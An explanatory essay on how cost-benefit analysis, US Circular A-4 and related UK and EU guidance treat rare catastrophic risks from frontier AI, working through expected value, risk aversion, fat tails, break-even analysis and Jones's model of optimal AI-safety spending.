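# Expected value or worst cases: how cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation should treat catastrophic risk

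## Rare, enormous harms and the rules for weighing them

Governments usually judge a proposed rule by cost-benefit analysis. Officials estimate what the rule will cost and what harm it will prevent, put both into money where they can, and compare the totals in a written regulatory impact assessment. The method is easiest to apply to harms that happen often, such as car crashes, because officials can count them. Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are harder to judge. Much of their cost comes soon and is fairly predictable. The main benefit supporters claim is a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is.

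A regulator might have to decide whether developers must safety-test every new frontier model before release. US legislators face roughly this decision now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

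Part of the cost of regulation is the labor needed to comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how economists estimated the cost of the risk assessments that California's privacy law requires of businesses. They multiplied 120 hours per firm in the first year by a blended wage of $56.40 an hour and by the number of firms, which gave $89 million for a low count of firms and $177 million for a medium one. A testing rule for frontier models would affect far fewer companies and require much more work from each, but its cost could be calculated the same way. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a panel of forecasters linked rapid AI progress to over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year jump in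 life expectancy. A rule that slows AI down would delay some of those gains.

The same panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast. Experts' estimates of such risks vary widely. When 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in a 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, as Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

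Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the reader knows the threshold used. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER bill, in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, used thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

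### Expected value, and the price of a risk of death

Expected value is the sum of all outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that the testing rule costs $3 billion. Without it there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and testing halves that chance. The expected loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the rule saves more on average than it costs. If the chance is instead 1 in 10,000, the rule saves $500 million on average, far less than it costs. A tenfold disagreement about the probability is enough to reverse the result, and Kauk cites a gap of about that size between domain experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events.

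Cost-benefit analysis values deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure is therefore a price for small changes in risk, not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for their life. US agencies use about $10 million, and some use more. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

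The economist Charles Jones applied the $10 million figure to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considered a 1% risk of death for everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so $100,000 is more than a year's income. Jones points out that this compares a yearly flow with a stock, since the $100,000 buys safety for all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and by the same arithmetic a rule that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth $1,000 per person. A 1% risk is also far bigger than the risks economists use to derive the $10 million, so multiplying the two applies that figure some way beyond the evidence for it.

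### Expected welfare

Money is a poor measure of very large losses, because a dollar matters more to people who have few of them. Expected welfare is expected value computed on well-being instead of money. Economists commonly write the well-being that comes from consumption c as

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

with the logarithm of c taking over when θ is exactly 1. The number θ is relative risk aversion, which says how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. Jones uses θ = 2. At that value an extra dollar does four times as much good for someone with half the consumption.

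Take a society that consumes 100 units and faces a 1% chance of dropping to 10. Its expected loss is 1% of 90, or 0.9. With θ = 2 the formula reduces to −1/c, which gives −0.01 at a consumption of 100 and −0.1 at a consumption of 10. Expected welfare is then 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × (−0.1) = −0.0109, and a society with a guaranteed 91.7 units would have exactly the same. So it would be worth giving up as much as 8.3 units to be rid of the risk, about nine times the expected loss. Other values of θ give other answers:

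| Relative risk aversion θ | Most the society would give up to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 (a dollar is a dollar) | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 29.1 |

The probability is 1% in every row, so all of the extra caution comes from the curvature of the welfare function, which makes the fall from 100 to 10 count for more than ninety times the loss of one unit. Someone who maximises expected welfare can therefore be very cautious about disasters. The disagreement with rival criteria is over whether the worst cases deserve weight beyond what the curvature already gives them. The table also shows how much the extra caution depends on θ.

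When θ is 1 or more, the function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The economist Martin Weitzman based his "dismal theorem" about climate risk partly on this feature. Because death is not the same as very low consumption, Jones adds a constant to the formula, counts extinction as zero, and sets the value of an average American's remaining life at the same $10 million.

### Thin tails and fat tails

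So far the probabilities have come as given. For rare disasters a good deal depends on how quickly they shrink as the losses grow.

Heights have a thin tail. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and nobody on record has reached nine feet, so adding one more man to a sample hardly moves the average. Stock prices are more prone to extremes. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a paper on how US agencies should treat extreme risks, compares monthly changes in the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2021 with a normal distribution, or bell curve, of the same mean and spread. Under the bell curve, the largest expected monthly gain would be around 16% and the largest loss around 15%. The actual figures were 50.3% and 26.4%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes show a similar pattern.

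A fat-tailed distribution is one whose extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, so that rare events can dominate the average. Researchers draw the boundary in different places, and the results below hold for one exact form, the power law:

P(X > x) = (k/x)^a, for every x of at least k

Here X is the size of a loss, k is the smallest loss in the distribution, and a determines how fast the tail thins. A loss twice as large is half as likely if a is 1 and a quarter as likely if a is 2.

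The average follows from a standard fact: for a quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve P(X > x). Up to k that area is k, because every loss is at least that big. Beyond k it is the integral of (k/x)^a from k to infinity, which comes to k/(a − 1) as long as a is greater than 1. Adding the two pieces gives

mean = a·k / (a − 1), for a > 1

With a = 2, the mean is twice the smallest loss, k. With a = 1.1 it is 11 times k, and with a = 1.01 it is 101 times k. At a = 1 the mean is infinite, because losses from k to 10k contribute 2.3k, losses from 10k to 100k contribute another 2.3k, and so does every tenfold range after that. The mean is also infinite for a below 1, where each tenfold range contributes more than the one before.

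This makes the average hard to learn from experience. When a = 1.1, the mean exists, but half of it comes from losses more than a thousand times the minimum, and only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. An analyst with a record of 100 past losses therefore has a 95% chance of having seen none of them. The record will look orderly, and the average the analyst computes from it will usually be much too low. When a is 1 or less, there is no finite mean, and the computed average keeps climbing, in jumps, however long the record grows.

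Real losses do have a ceiling, since a disaster cannot kill more people than there are. This makes the average loss finite, but it is still hard to estimate. With a = 0.5, for instance, raising the ceiling a hundredfold raises the average about tenfold, so the estimate depends mostly on where the analyst sets the ceiling. Phillips-Robins raises the same difficulty about putting a lower bound on welfare at human extinction, because the result then depends heavily on exactly where the bound is set.

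Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a crude guess at what experts believe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median chance of one killing over a tenth of humanity by then was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. From the first threshold to the second, the death toll rises about 16-million-fold, while the probability falls by a factor of roughly 12 to 60. A power law through the two points would have an a of around 0.2. That figure is unreliable because it rests on only two medians and the lower threshold mixes deaths with money, but it does suggest that these experts think the probability of a disaster falls very slowly as its size increases.

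### Criteria that look to the tail

Three alternatives to expected welfare come up often in the debate over catastrophic risk. Conditional Value at Risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or in another chosen share. In the invented example above, the expected loss without the rule is $10 billion over all cases but $200 billion over the worst 5% (assuming nothing else goes wrong). Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before the probability of serious harm is established. Versions of it appear in international and environmental law.

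Conditional value at risk (CVaR), like expected welfare, requires a probability distribution. Maximin and the precautionary principle are meant for decision-makers who don't have one.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chances can be quantified, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where outcomes can be named but no probabilities can be assigned to them. John Maynard Keynes's examples, given in 1937, were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

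*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates risk with a new medicine that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage is and how it harms the patient. They don't yet know its probability at a given dose, but they can estimate it from trials. For an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design, one can name the outcome, but no trial or past frequency yields its probability. Regulators are often between these cases. They may be confident, say, that a probability lies between 1% and 10% but have no grounds for preferring any figure in that range.

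Ignorance goes further, in that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues think this is true of frontier AI, which therefore poses a problem beyond the one Knight described. They sort catastrophic events into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those that nobody has imagined, and they warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. Some writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for ignorance too, but it helps to keep the terms apart because the remedies differ. More data or better judgement may eventually supply a missing probability, but someone has to think of an event before anyone can estimate anything about it.

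### Three disputes

People who agree on these definitions still reach opposite conclusions about the testing rule, mostly because they disagree about probabilities, fanaticism and paralysis.

Commentators disagree about whether an AI catastrophe can be given a usable probability. Axios journalists wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, even though industry insiders trade estimates they call "p(doom)". The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that describing such disasters with probabilities misleads everybody. Phillips-Robins replies that a regulator cannot avoid probabilities, because every decision, including doing nothing, rests on an implicit judgment about how likely the harm is.

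Fanaticism means letting an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough gain or loss outweigh any ordinary certain benefit. Phillips-Robins imagines a choice between a programme to cut air pollution, which is highly likely to save a few thousand lives, and research with a tiny, hard-to-estimate chance of averting human extinction. If we value survival highly enough, the research ranks higher at almost any probability above zero. Many people find that absurd, but it is awkward to avoid, because a series of small steps can lead to the same conclusion. Each step gives up a little probability for a vastly bigger payoff and looks like a good trade on its own.

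The paralysis objection says that a precautionary rule forbids every option, because each carries some risk of disaster. AI might destroy humanity, but blocking it might prevent cures for deadly diseases, so a regulator told to avoid catastrophe could have grounds to reject either choice. A common reply is to apply the rule only to threats above some threshold of plausibility. Critics say that setting the threshold requires the probabilities the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Defenders answer that officials can tell credible threats from fanciful ones without assigning a numerical probability to either.

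## How official cost-benefit guidance treats catastrophic harm

US agencies have had to weigh costs against benefits since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to regulate only where the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires that benefits "justify" costs. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, note that Clinton's order has remained in force under every administration since, and that the current one has formally endorsed it. An agency drafts a rule and an analysis of it, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews both. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to analysts in a document called Circular A-4. The circular has changed twice since 2023, and the two versions differ on points that matter a good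 deal for rare disasters.

### Building an impact assessment

The hypothetical testing rule discussed earlier costs $3 billion and halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. To evaluate it, the analyst starts with a baseline, the world as it would be without the rule. Developers already run some safety tests voluntarily, so the analyst credits the rule only for the testing it adds. For AI, the baseline is itself a forecast about a technology that changes within months.

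The analyst then sets out the options, such as testing only the largest models or requiring outside testers. For each option, the analyst lists the effects, measures them where possible and converts them into money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths. The assessment describes in words any effects that can't be converted. This step works poorly for extinction. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the statistical value of everyone alive leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

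Effects in different years then need a common scale. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

today, where r is the discount rate. Suppose the testing rule's $3 billion cost falls due now and its $5 billion expected saving comes in 20 years. At 2% a year the saving is worth $3.4 billion and the rule passes. At 3% it is worth $2.8 billion and the rule fails, and at 7% it is worth only $1.3 billion.

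In the last step, the uncertainty analysis, the analyst varies the assumptions and reports a range of results. This range can leave out a catastrophe entirely. The testing rule prevents a disaster in one case out of 2,000 and nothing in the rest, so its median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile benefits are all zero, although its average benefit is $5 billion. A reader who saw only the 5th-to-95th percentile range would conclude that the rule does nothing.

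Analysts usually use the average, or expected value, as the headline figure. One reason is that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so separate teams can estimate separate effects and add them up. This doesn't work for medians or worst cases. Another reason is that a government makes thousands of decisions. If the outcomes are independent and none is too large, good and bad luck roughly cancel, so choosing the option with the best average each time gives close to the best total.

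The procedure starts only after an agency has decided to propose a rule. Livermore thinks this matters more for catastrophic risk than any flaw in the method, because disasters are more likely to result from government inaction than from a rash rule, and agencies don't have to write a cost-benefit analysis when they do nothing. Livermore proposes a standing government-wide review, led by OIRA, to identify catastrophic risks and worthwhile ways to reduce them, including research subsidies and new legislation. A modest precedent is the "prompt letters" that OIRA sent under George W. Bush, urging agencies to act on risks they were neglecting.

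### Why a state might ignore risk, and when it can't

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the best-known argument that a government should be risk neutral, which means looking only at the average. Suppose a public project will gain or lose $1 billion with equal probability, and taxpayers share the result equally. A risk-averse taxpayer would pay something to be rid of their share of the gamble. For small gambles the amount is roughly

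½ × (θ / c) × (variance of the share)

where c is the person's consumption and θ is relative risk aversion. Let θ be 2 and c be $50,000. With a million taxpayers, each stands to gain or lose $1,000 and would pay about $20 to avoid it, or $20 million in all. With 100 million taxpayers, each stands to gain or lose $10 and would pay a fifth of a cent, or $200,000 in all. Each person's variance falls with the square of the number of people, while the number of people to add up rises only in proportion. Spread the gamble widely enough and the cost of bearing it disappears.

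Two conditions have to hold: the total at stake must be fixed, so that more people means smaller shares, and the outcome must be unrelated to how well off people otherwise are. Both are reasonable for a dam or a labelling rule, but a global catastrophe violates them. Each additional person exposed is another life at risk, so the total at stake grows with the number of people, and the loss comes when everyone's income is collapsing. The society in the earlier example has already spread its risk over everyone, yet with θ at 2 it would still pay about nine times the expected loss to eliminate that risk.

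### Circular A-4 in 2003 and 2023

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 follows Arrow and Lind in telling analysts to assume by default that society is risk neutral, and to explain their reasons if they assume anything else. It also tells them to avoid relying on worst-case estimates, because nobody can calculate an expected value from a worst case alone. Its standard discount rates are 3% and 7%.

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) moved the default. It told agencies to take risk aversion into account where that was practicable and appropriate, and to explain themselves if they stayed risk neutral in cases where people could not fully insure. An analyst could ignore risk aversion where a rule had only modest effects on each person, which is more or less Arrow and Lind's case. The tool for everything else was the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that people value as highly as the uncertain one.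 OMB supplied a formula for it based on the same welfare function that Jones uses, and a default of 1.4 for the curvature parameter (chosen for weighting gains to rich and poor, with a warning that estimates of risk aversion vary). Applied to the society with 100 units and a 1% chance of falling to 10, the formula gives

100 × [0.01 × 0.1^(−0.4) + 0.99]^(−2.5) ≈ 96.3

So removing the risk is worth 3.7 units, about four times the expected loss. An analyst who used the 2003 default would value removing it at 0.9 units.

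By the same reasoning, OMB instructs agencies to place a higher value on a rule that helps most when things are otherwise going badly than on one with the same average benefit that helps most in good times. Protection against catastrophe is a very clear example of the first kind.

LawAI (2023), a legal research institute, asked OMB during the drafting to make clear that agencies must count catastrophic and existential threats even when they are very unlikely. OMB partly met this request in the final text by telling agencies not to drop an effect simply because its estimate was highly uncertain, since even a rough estimate is often more accurate than an implicit zero. It also told them to be particularly careful in interpreting highly speculative effects, and conceded that asking people what they would pay works poorly for unprecedented risks and for risks to future generations. Where nobody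 could judge the likelihoods, an agency could present several scenarios without probabilities, as it can under the 2003 text. OMB remained wary of worst-case analysis, which it described as "of limited use" for conveying uncertainty, and neither version supports maximin.

Both versions let an agency consider postponing a rule. Suppose officials think the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and that they could find out which with a year's research. Adopting the testing rule now saves $5 billion in the first case and $0.5 billion in the second, an average of $2.75 billion, which is less than the rule's $3 billion cost. If they wait, they can adopt the rule only if the risk turns out to be high. If a tenth of the danger falls within the year of waiting, the delayed rule saves $4.5 billion, a net gain of $1.5 billion. Since there is a one-half probability that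 the risk is high, waiting is worth $0.75 billion on average, which is better than adopting the rule now or never adopting it.

If half the danger falls within that year, the late rule saves only $2.5 billion and waiting is worth nothing. In 2003 OMB presented deferral mainly as a way to collect missing data, though it told agencies to count any harm from the delay. In 2023 it stressed that delaying a rule's effects can be especially costly when the rule guards against irreversible harm. For AI, whether to wait depends on how fast the danger is growing compared with the evidence.

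The 2023 text lasted little more than a year. In Executive Order 14192, signed on January 31, 2025, the White House (2025) instructed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. The 2023 text's treatment of catastrophe seems to have had little to do with the revocation. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes opponents of strict regulation objecting to revisions that generally made rules look better, such as lower discount rates, attention to who gains and loses, and counting climate benefits worldwide. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB had kept the global perspective and the income weights after public comment, and had raised the discount rate only from 1.7% in the draft to 2%. The revocation also removed the pages on risk aversion. An agency may still depart from risk neutrality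 under the 2003 text, but it now has to justify doing so.

### What Executive Order 14192 does to benefits

The same order requires an agency to find ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, and to offset the new rule's cost with the savings from the repeals. From fiscal year 2026, each agency also has a cap, which can be negative, on the total cost it may add. Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), agencies convert costs and savings to present values at 7%. They still treat an effect as a benefit if they have traditionally recorded it as one, and they leave benefits out of the total.

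For the testing rule, this means the agency must find savings elsewhere with a present value of $3 billion, whether the rule prevents an expected loss of $5 billion or $5 trillion. Conversely, an agency that repeals a safety rule counts the whole compliance cost as a saving, with no deduction for the protection people lose.

Clark insists that the order does not change how benefits inform decisions, since agencies must still show under Executive Order 12866 that benefits justify costs. Fraas and colleagues argue that the order in effect replaces that test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. Clark is formally right, because a new rule now has to pass both tests. In practice, however, the second test is a budget, and a rule to prevent catastrophe does worst under such a budget because its costs are the most certain thing about it and its benefits are not counted.

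Rules whose main direct benefit is to national security can be exempt from the offsets if OIRA agrees that they meet the conditions, which include a cost-benefit analysis showing that benefit. A rule on AI-assisted weapons might qualify. Agencies usually get only extra time to find offsets for emergency rules and for rules with a deadline set by Congress or a court.

The main changes in 2026 have been in practice. In January the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on gas turbine emissions without putting a figure on the health benefits, though it had routinely given such figures for some 30 years. The agency cited uncertainty about how pollution spreads, how it affects health and how to value early deaths. Fraas and colleagues object that the resulting analysis gives small savings for business in dollars but describes the lost health benefits only in words. An agency that finds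 the effects of air pollution too uncertain to quantify would presumably reach the same conclusion about an AI catastrophe, for which the evidence is far thinner.

American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counted 57 deregulatory rules during the year, with claimed savings of $1.1 trillion, against 10 regulatory ones costing $45.7 billion. That is fewer than ten repeals for each new rule, though agencies can carry over repeals from earlier years. The official record is incomplete. At midyear, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) reported that the government had published neither its fall 2025 nor its spring 2026 regulatory agenda. In February, Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, restated the case for updating the 2003 guidance, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances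 in Scholarship*.

### Britain and the European Union

The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5%, which falls in steps after 30 years. One percentage point of that rate accounts for "catastrophic risk", the yearly chance of an event so devastating that it wipes out, or at least radically changes, the returns from a policy. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event in 50 years is about 40%. The Green Book uses the 1% to reduce the value of future benefits and treats the risk as fixed. The discount rate doesn't count the benefit of a policy meant to lower that risk, and the policy's supporters have to estimate that benefit separately.

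For ordinary risks, British analysts, like American ones, multiply probability by cost. They also report "switching values", the values that assumptions would have to reach to reverse the recommendation, and can analyse the option of waiting.

In its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines and toolbox, the European Commission recommends a 3% discount rate and lets officials score options against several criteria when they can't put a monetary value on every effect. The larger difference is legal, because the EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, and the toolbox includes the principle in risk management more generally. Officials may act on incomplete evidence of serious harm, but under a Commission communication of 2000 they must still examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science improves. Cost-benefit analysis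 therefore still helps to decide what they do. The Commission also has a "one in, one out" policy for offsetting new burdens, which is far milder than the American ten-for-one policy.

| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today of $5 billion in 20 years | When probabilities are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 text (reinstated) | 3% and 7% | $2.8 billion and $1.3 billion | Scenarios, break-even analysis |
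| US, 2023 text (withdrawn) | 2% | $3.4 billion | Scenarios, switch points |
| UK Green Book, 2022 edition | 3.5% | $2.5 billion | Scenarios, switching values |
| EU guidelines and toolbox | 3% | $2.8 billion | Scenarios, precautionary principle |

On these figures the $3 billion testing rule passes only under the guidance that the US has withdrawn.

### Break-even analysis

Switching values are part of a wider method called break-even analysis, which works out how likely or how large a harm must be for a rule to be worth its cost. The 2003 Circular recommends this method when an important effect has not been quantified. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, gives an easy case. A rule costs $100 million, and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, but the agency doesn't know how likely any figure in that range is. The agency should still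 go ahead, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

If the range instead starts at zero, the rule is worthwhile at some points in the range but not at others, and somebody has to judge which are more likely. If the only possibilities are nothing and $5 billion, the rule breaks even when the larger figure has a 2% chance. That threshold is useful if officials can tell whether the actual chance is above or below 2%.

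With AI they often can't. Write p for the chance of disaster without the rule, e for the share of that chance the rule removes, L for the loss and C for the cost. The rule breaks even when

p = C / (e × L)

For the testing rule, the threshold is $3 billion divided by half of $10 trillion, or 0.06%. AI researchers' 2023 estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment fell on both sides of that figure. A $10 trillion loss is also much smaller than extinction, and presumably more likely. There is also very little evidence about e, the share of the risk that testing removes. If testing removes a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises tenfold, to 0.6%.

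A different difficulty is that as the estimated loss grows, almost any rule eventually passes at almost any probability. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. With that figure in place of $10 trillion, the testing rule breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a larger estimate lowers the threshold further.

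Passing a break-even test also doesn't show how strict a rule should be. Suppose a tougher version of Sunstein's rule cost $1 billion and doubled the benefits, to between $300 million and $10 billion. The extra $900 million in costs would add between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits, so the agency would again need the probabilities. Break-even analysis settles the cases where benefits exceed costs, or fall short of them, at every plausible value. In other cases, it mostly helps officials see which number they disagree about.

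### Numbers with a written case

In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed amending Circular A-4 so that agencies would both quantify catastrophic risks in the standard way and defend the policy with a detailed qualitative argument. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle as a replacement for cost-benefit analysis. Under the proposal, agencies should not ignore a risk merely because its probability is below some arbitrary threshold. This would change practice at some agencies, and the Supreme Court has in certain circumstances allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero.

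One reason to describe catastrophic risks in words as well as numbers is that the numbers are fragile when the distribution of harm has a fat tail. Phillips-Robins also argues that officials should doubt extraordinary estimates. Officials know roughly what research grants or clean-up programmes usually achieve. If a calculation based on a very noisy guess ranks one programme millions of times above the rest, they should still rely mostly on that general experience. In some models, the expected benefit falls as the claimed payoff grows, because the claim's credibility falls faster than the payoff rises.

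A written case for the testing rule would have to describe how a model could cause the disaster, which tests would reveal the danger beforehand, and what the government could then do about it. A reader can check each step without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 1,000. The requirement would also expose a rule with huge estimated benefits that nobody can explain.

This approach is weakest when the written argument and the calculation disagree. Phillips-Robins allows that long shots are sometimes worth taking but offers no rule for recognising them, so much would depend on OIRA's judgement, which changes with administrations. The turbine rule illustrates a risk of relying on the written argument. An agency that may describe benefits in words can be tempted not to quantify them, and a description of lives saved tends to carry less weight than dollar figures.

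### What the AI laws came with

When Phillips-Robins wrote, no public regulatory assessment had tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned AI. No such assessment was required for the main AI laws passed since then.

The EU's AI Act had the fullest analysis. The impact assessment that the Commission published with its proposal in April 2021 estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system conforms. It listed reduced risks to safety and fundamental rights among the benefits but treated them as impossible to quantify. The assessment focused on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators added the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the Commission's figures cover neither the cost of those duties nor any catastrophe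 they might prevent.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are statutes, and state legislatures don't subject their own bills to the kind of analysis Circular A-4 describes. A bill usually gets a fiscal analysis or note, which estimates its cost to the government. That might include the staff needed to receive incident reports or bring enforcement cases. The note doesn't estimate the benefit of avoiding disasters, and it need not estimate what companies will spend or what society loses if useful products are delayed. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, using the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the federal FRONTIER bill, but gives no probability for it.

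If Congress passed one of the testing bills now before it, however, the Commerce Department would probably have to write its own assessment before issuing rules. Under Clark's guidance, the department's main baseline would be the world before the statute, so it would have to count the cost of everything Congress had ordered. It would then have to find savings to match that cost, unless the rule was exempt.

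## The case for expected welfare: what standard valuation says about AI risk

Some economists and philosophers think catastrophic risk needs no special decision rule. They argue that if governments valued the risk from AI as they already value the risks from cars and air pollution, they would spend far more on preventing disaster, even without giving extra weight to the worst cases or counting people who haven't been born. On this view, governments should apply their usual method to catastrophic risk, which they neglect because they don't currently do so.

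Jones begins by comparing AI to Covid. During the pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid, so the comparison shows only that people will accept large costs to avoid a fairly small risk of death. Working out how much to give up to reduce AI risk requires a model.

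### Jones's condition for the best level of spending

The model has one representative person with income y, who spends x on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy V, the well-being of the rest of their lives, which a factor β discounts to the present. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

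Another dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the well-being that dollar would have brought as consumption. It gains −δ′(x) × βV, which is the fall in the probability of death times the value of the life at stake. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiply both sides by x and divide by c × u′(c). The left side becomes x/c, or s/(1 − s), where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The right side splits into three factors:

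s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life relative to consumption

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. For the risk, Jones takes 1% over the next two decades. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times yearly US consumption of $56,000 per person. So

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and s itself is a shade lower. Jones offers this as a rough lower bound on the share of GDP worth spending. The 0.01 is simply a number that struck Jones as plausible, with no data behind it.

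### The full results

The quick calculation ignores the fact that effectiveness changes as spending rises. To deal with this, Jones assumes a particular curve:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

The risk is δ₀ with no spending and cannot fall below (1 − φ)δ₀, while α sets how quickly spending reduces it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. Relative risk aversion is 2, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

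| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Some value on one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges such as 0% to 2% for the risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar spent on safety yields less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction, either because the risk is tiny or because spending does little to reduce it. Raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10% lifts the average to 20.7% of GDP and lowers the share of runs with zero spending to 13%.

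Secondary accounts tend to mix up these figures, partly because several are just above 8%. Jones's conclusion adds to the confusion by describing the baseline assumptions and then giving the answer as "more than 8%".

### Ten years of spending, one year of consumption

These percentages look far too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of a year's GDP per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or nearly 1.6 years' GDP in total.

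The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period. The person in the model gives up consumption for ten years, but the figure of 180 is the ratio of the value of life to one year's consumption. The ratio to ten years' consumption is 18. Since the risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, correcting the ratio has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% then corresponds to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% to a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best amount is zero, and it stays zero until the risk reaches roughly 2.4%. Most of the simulations would also give zero. For a ten-year period, the quick lower bound drops from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year in the United States.

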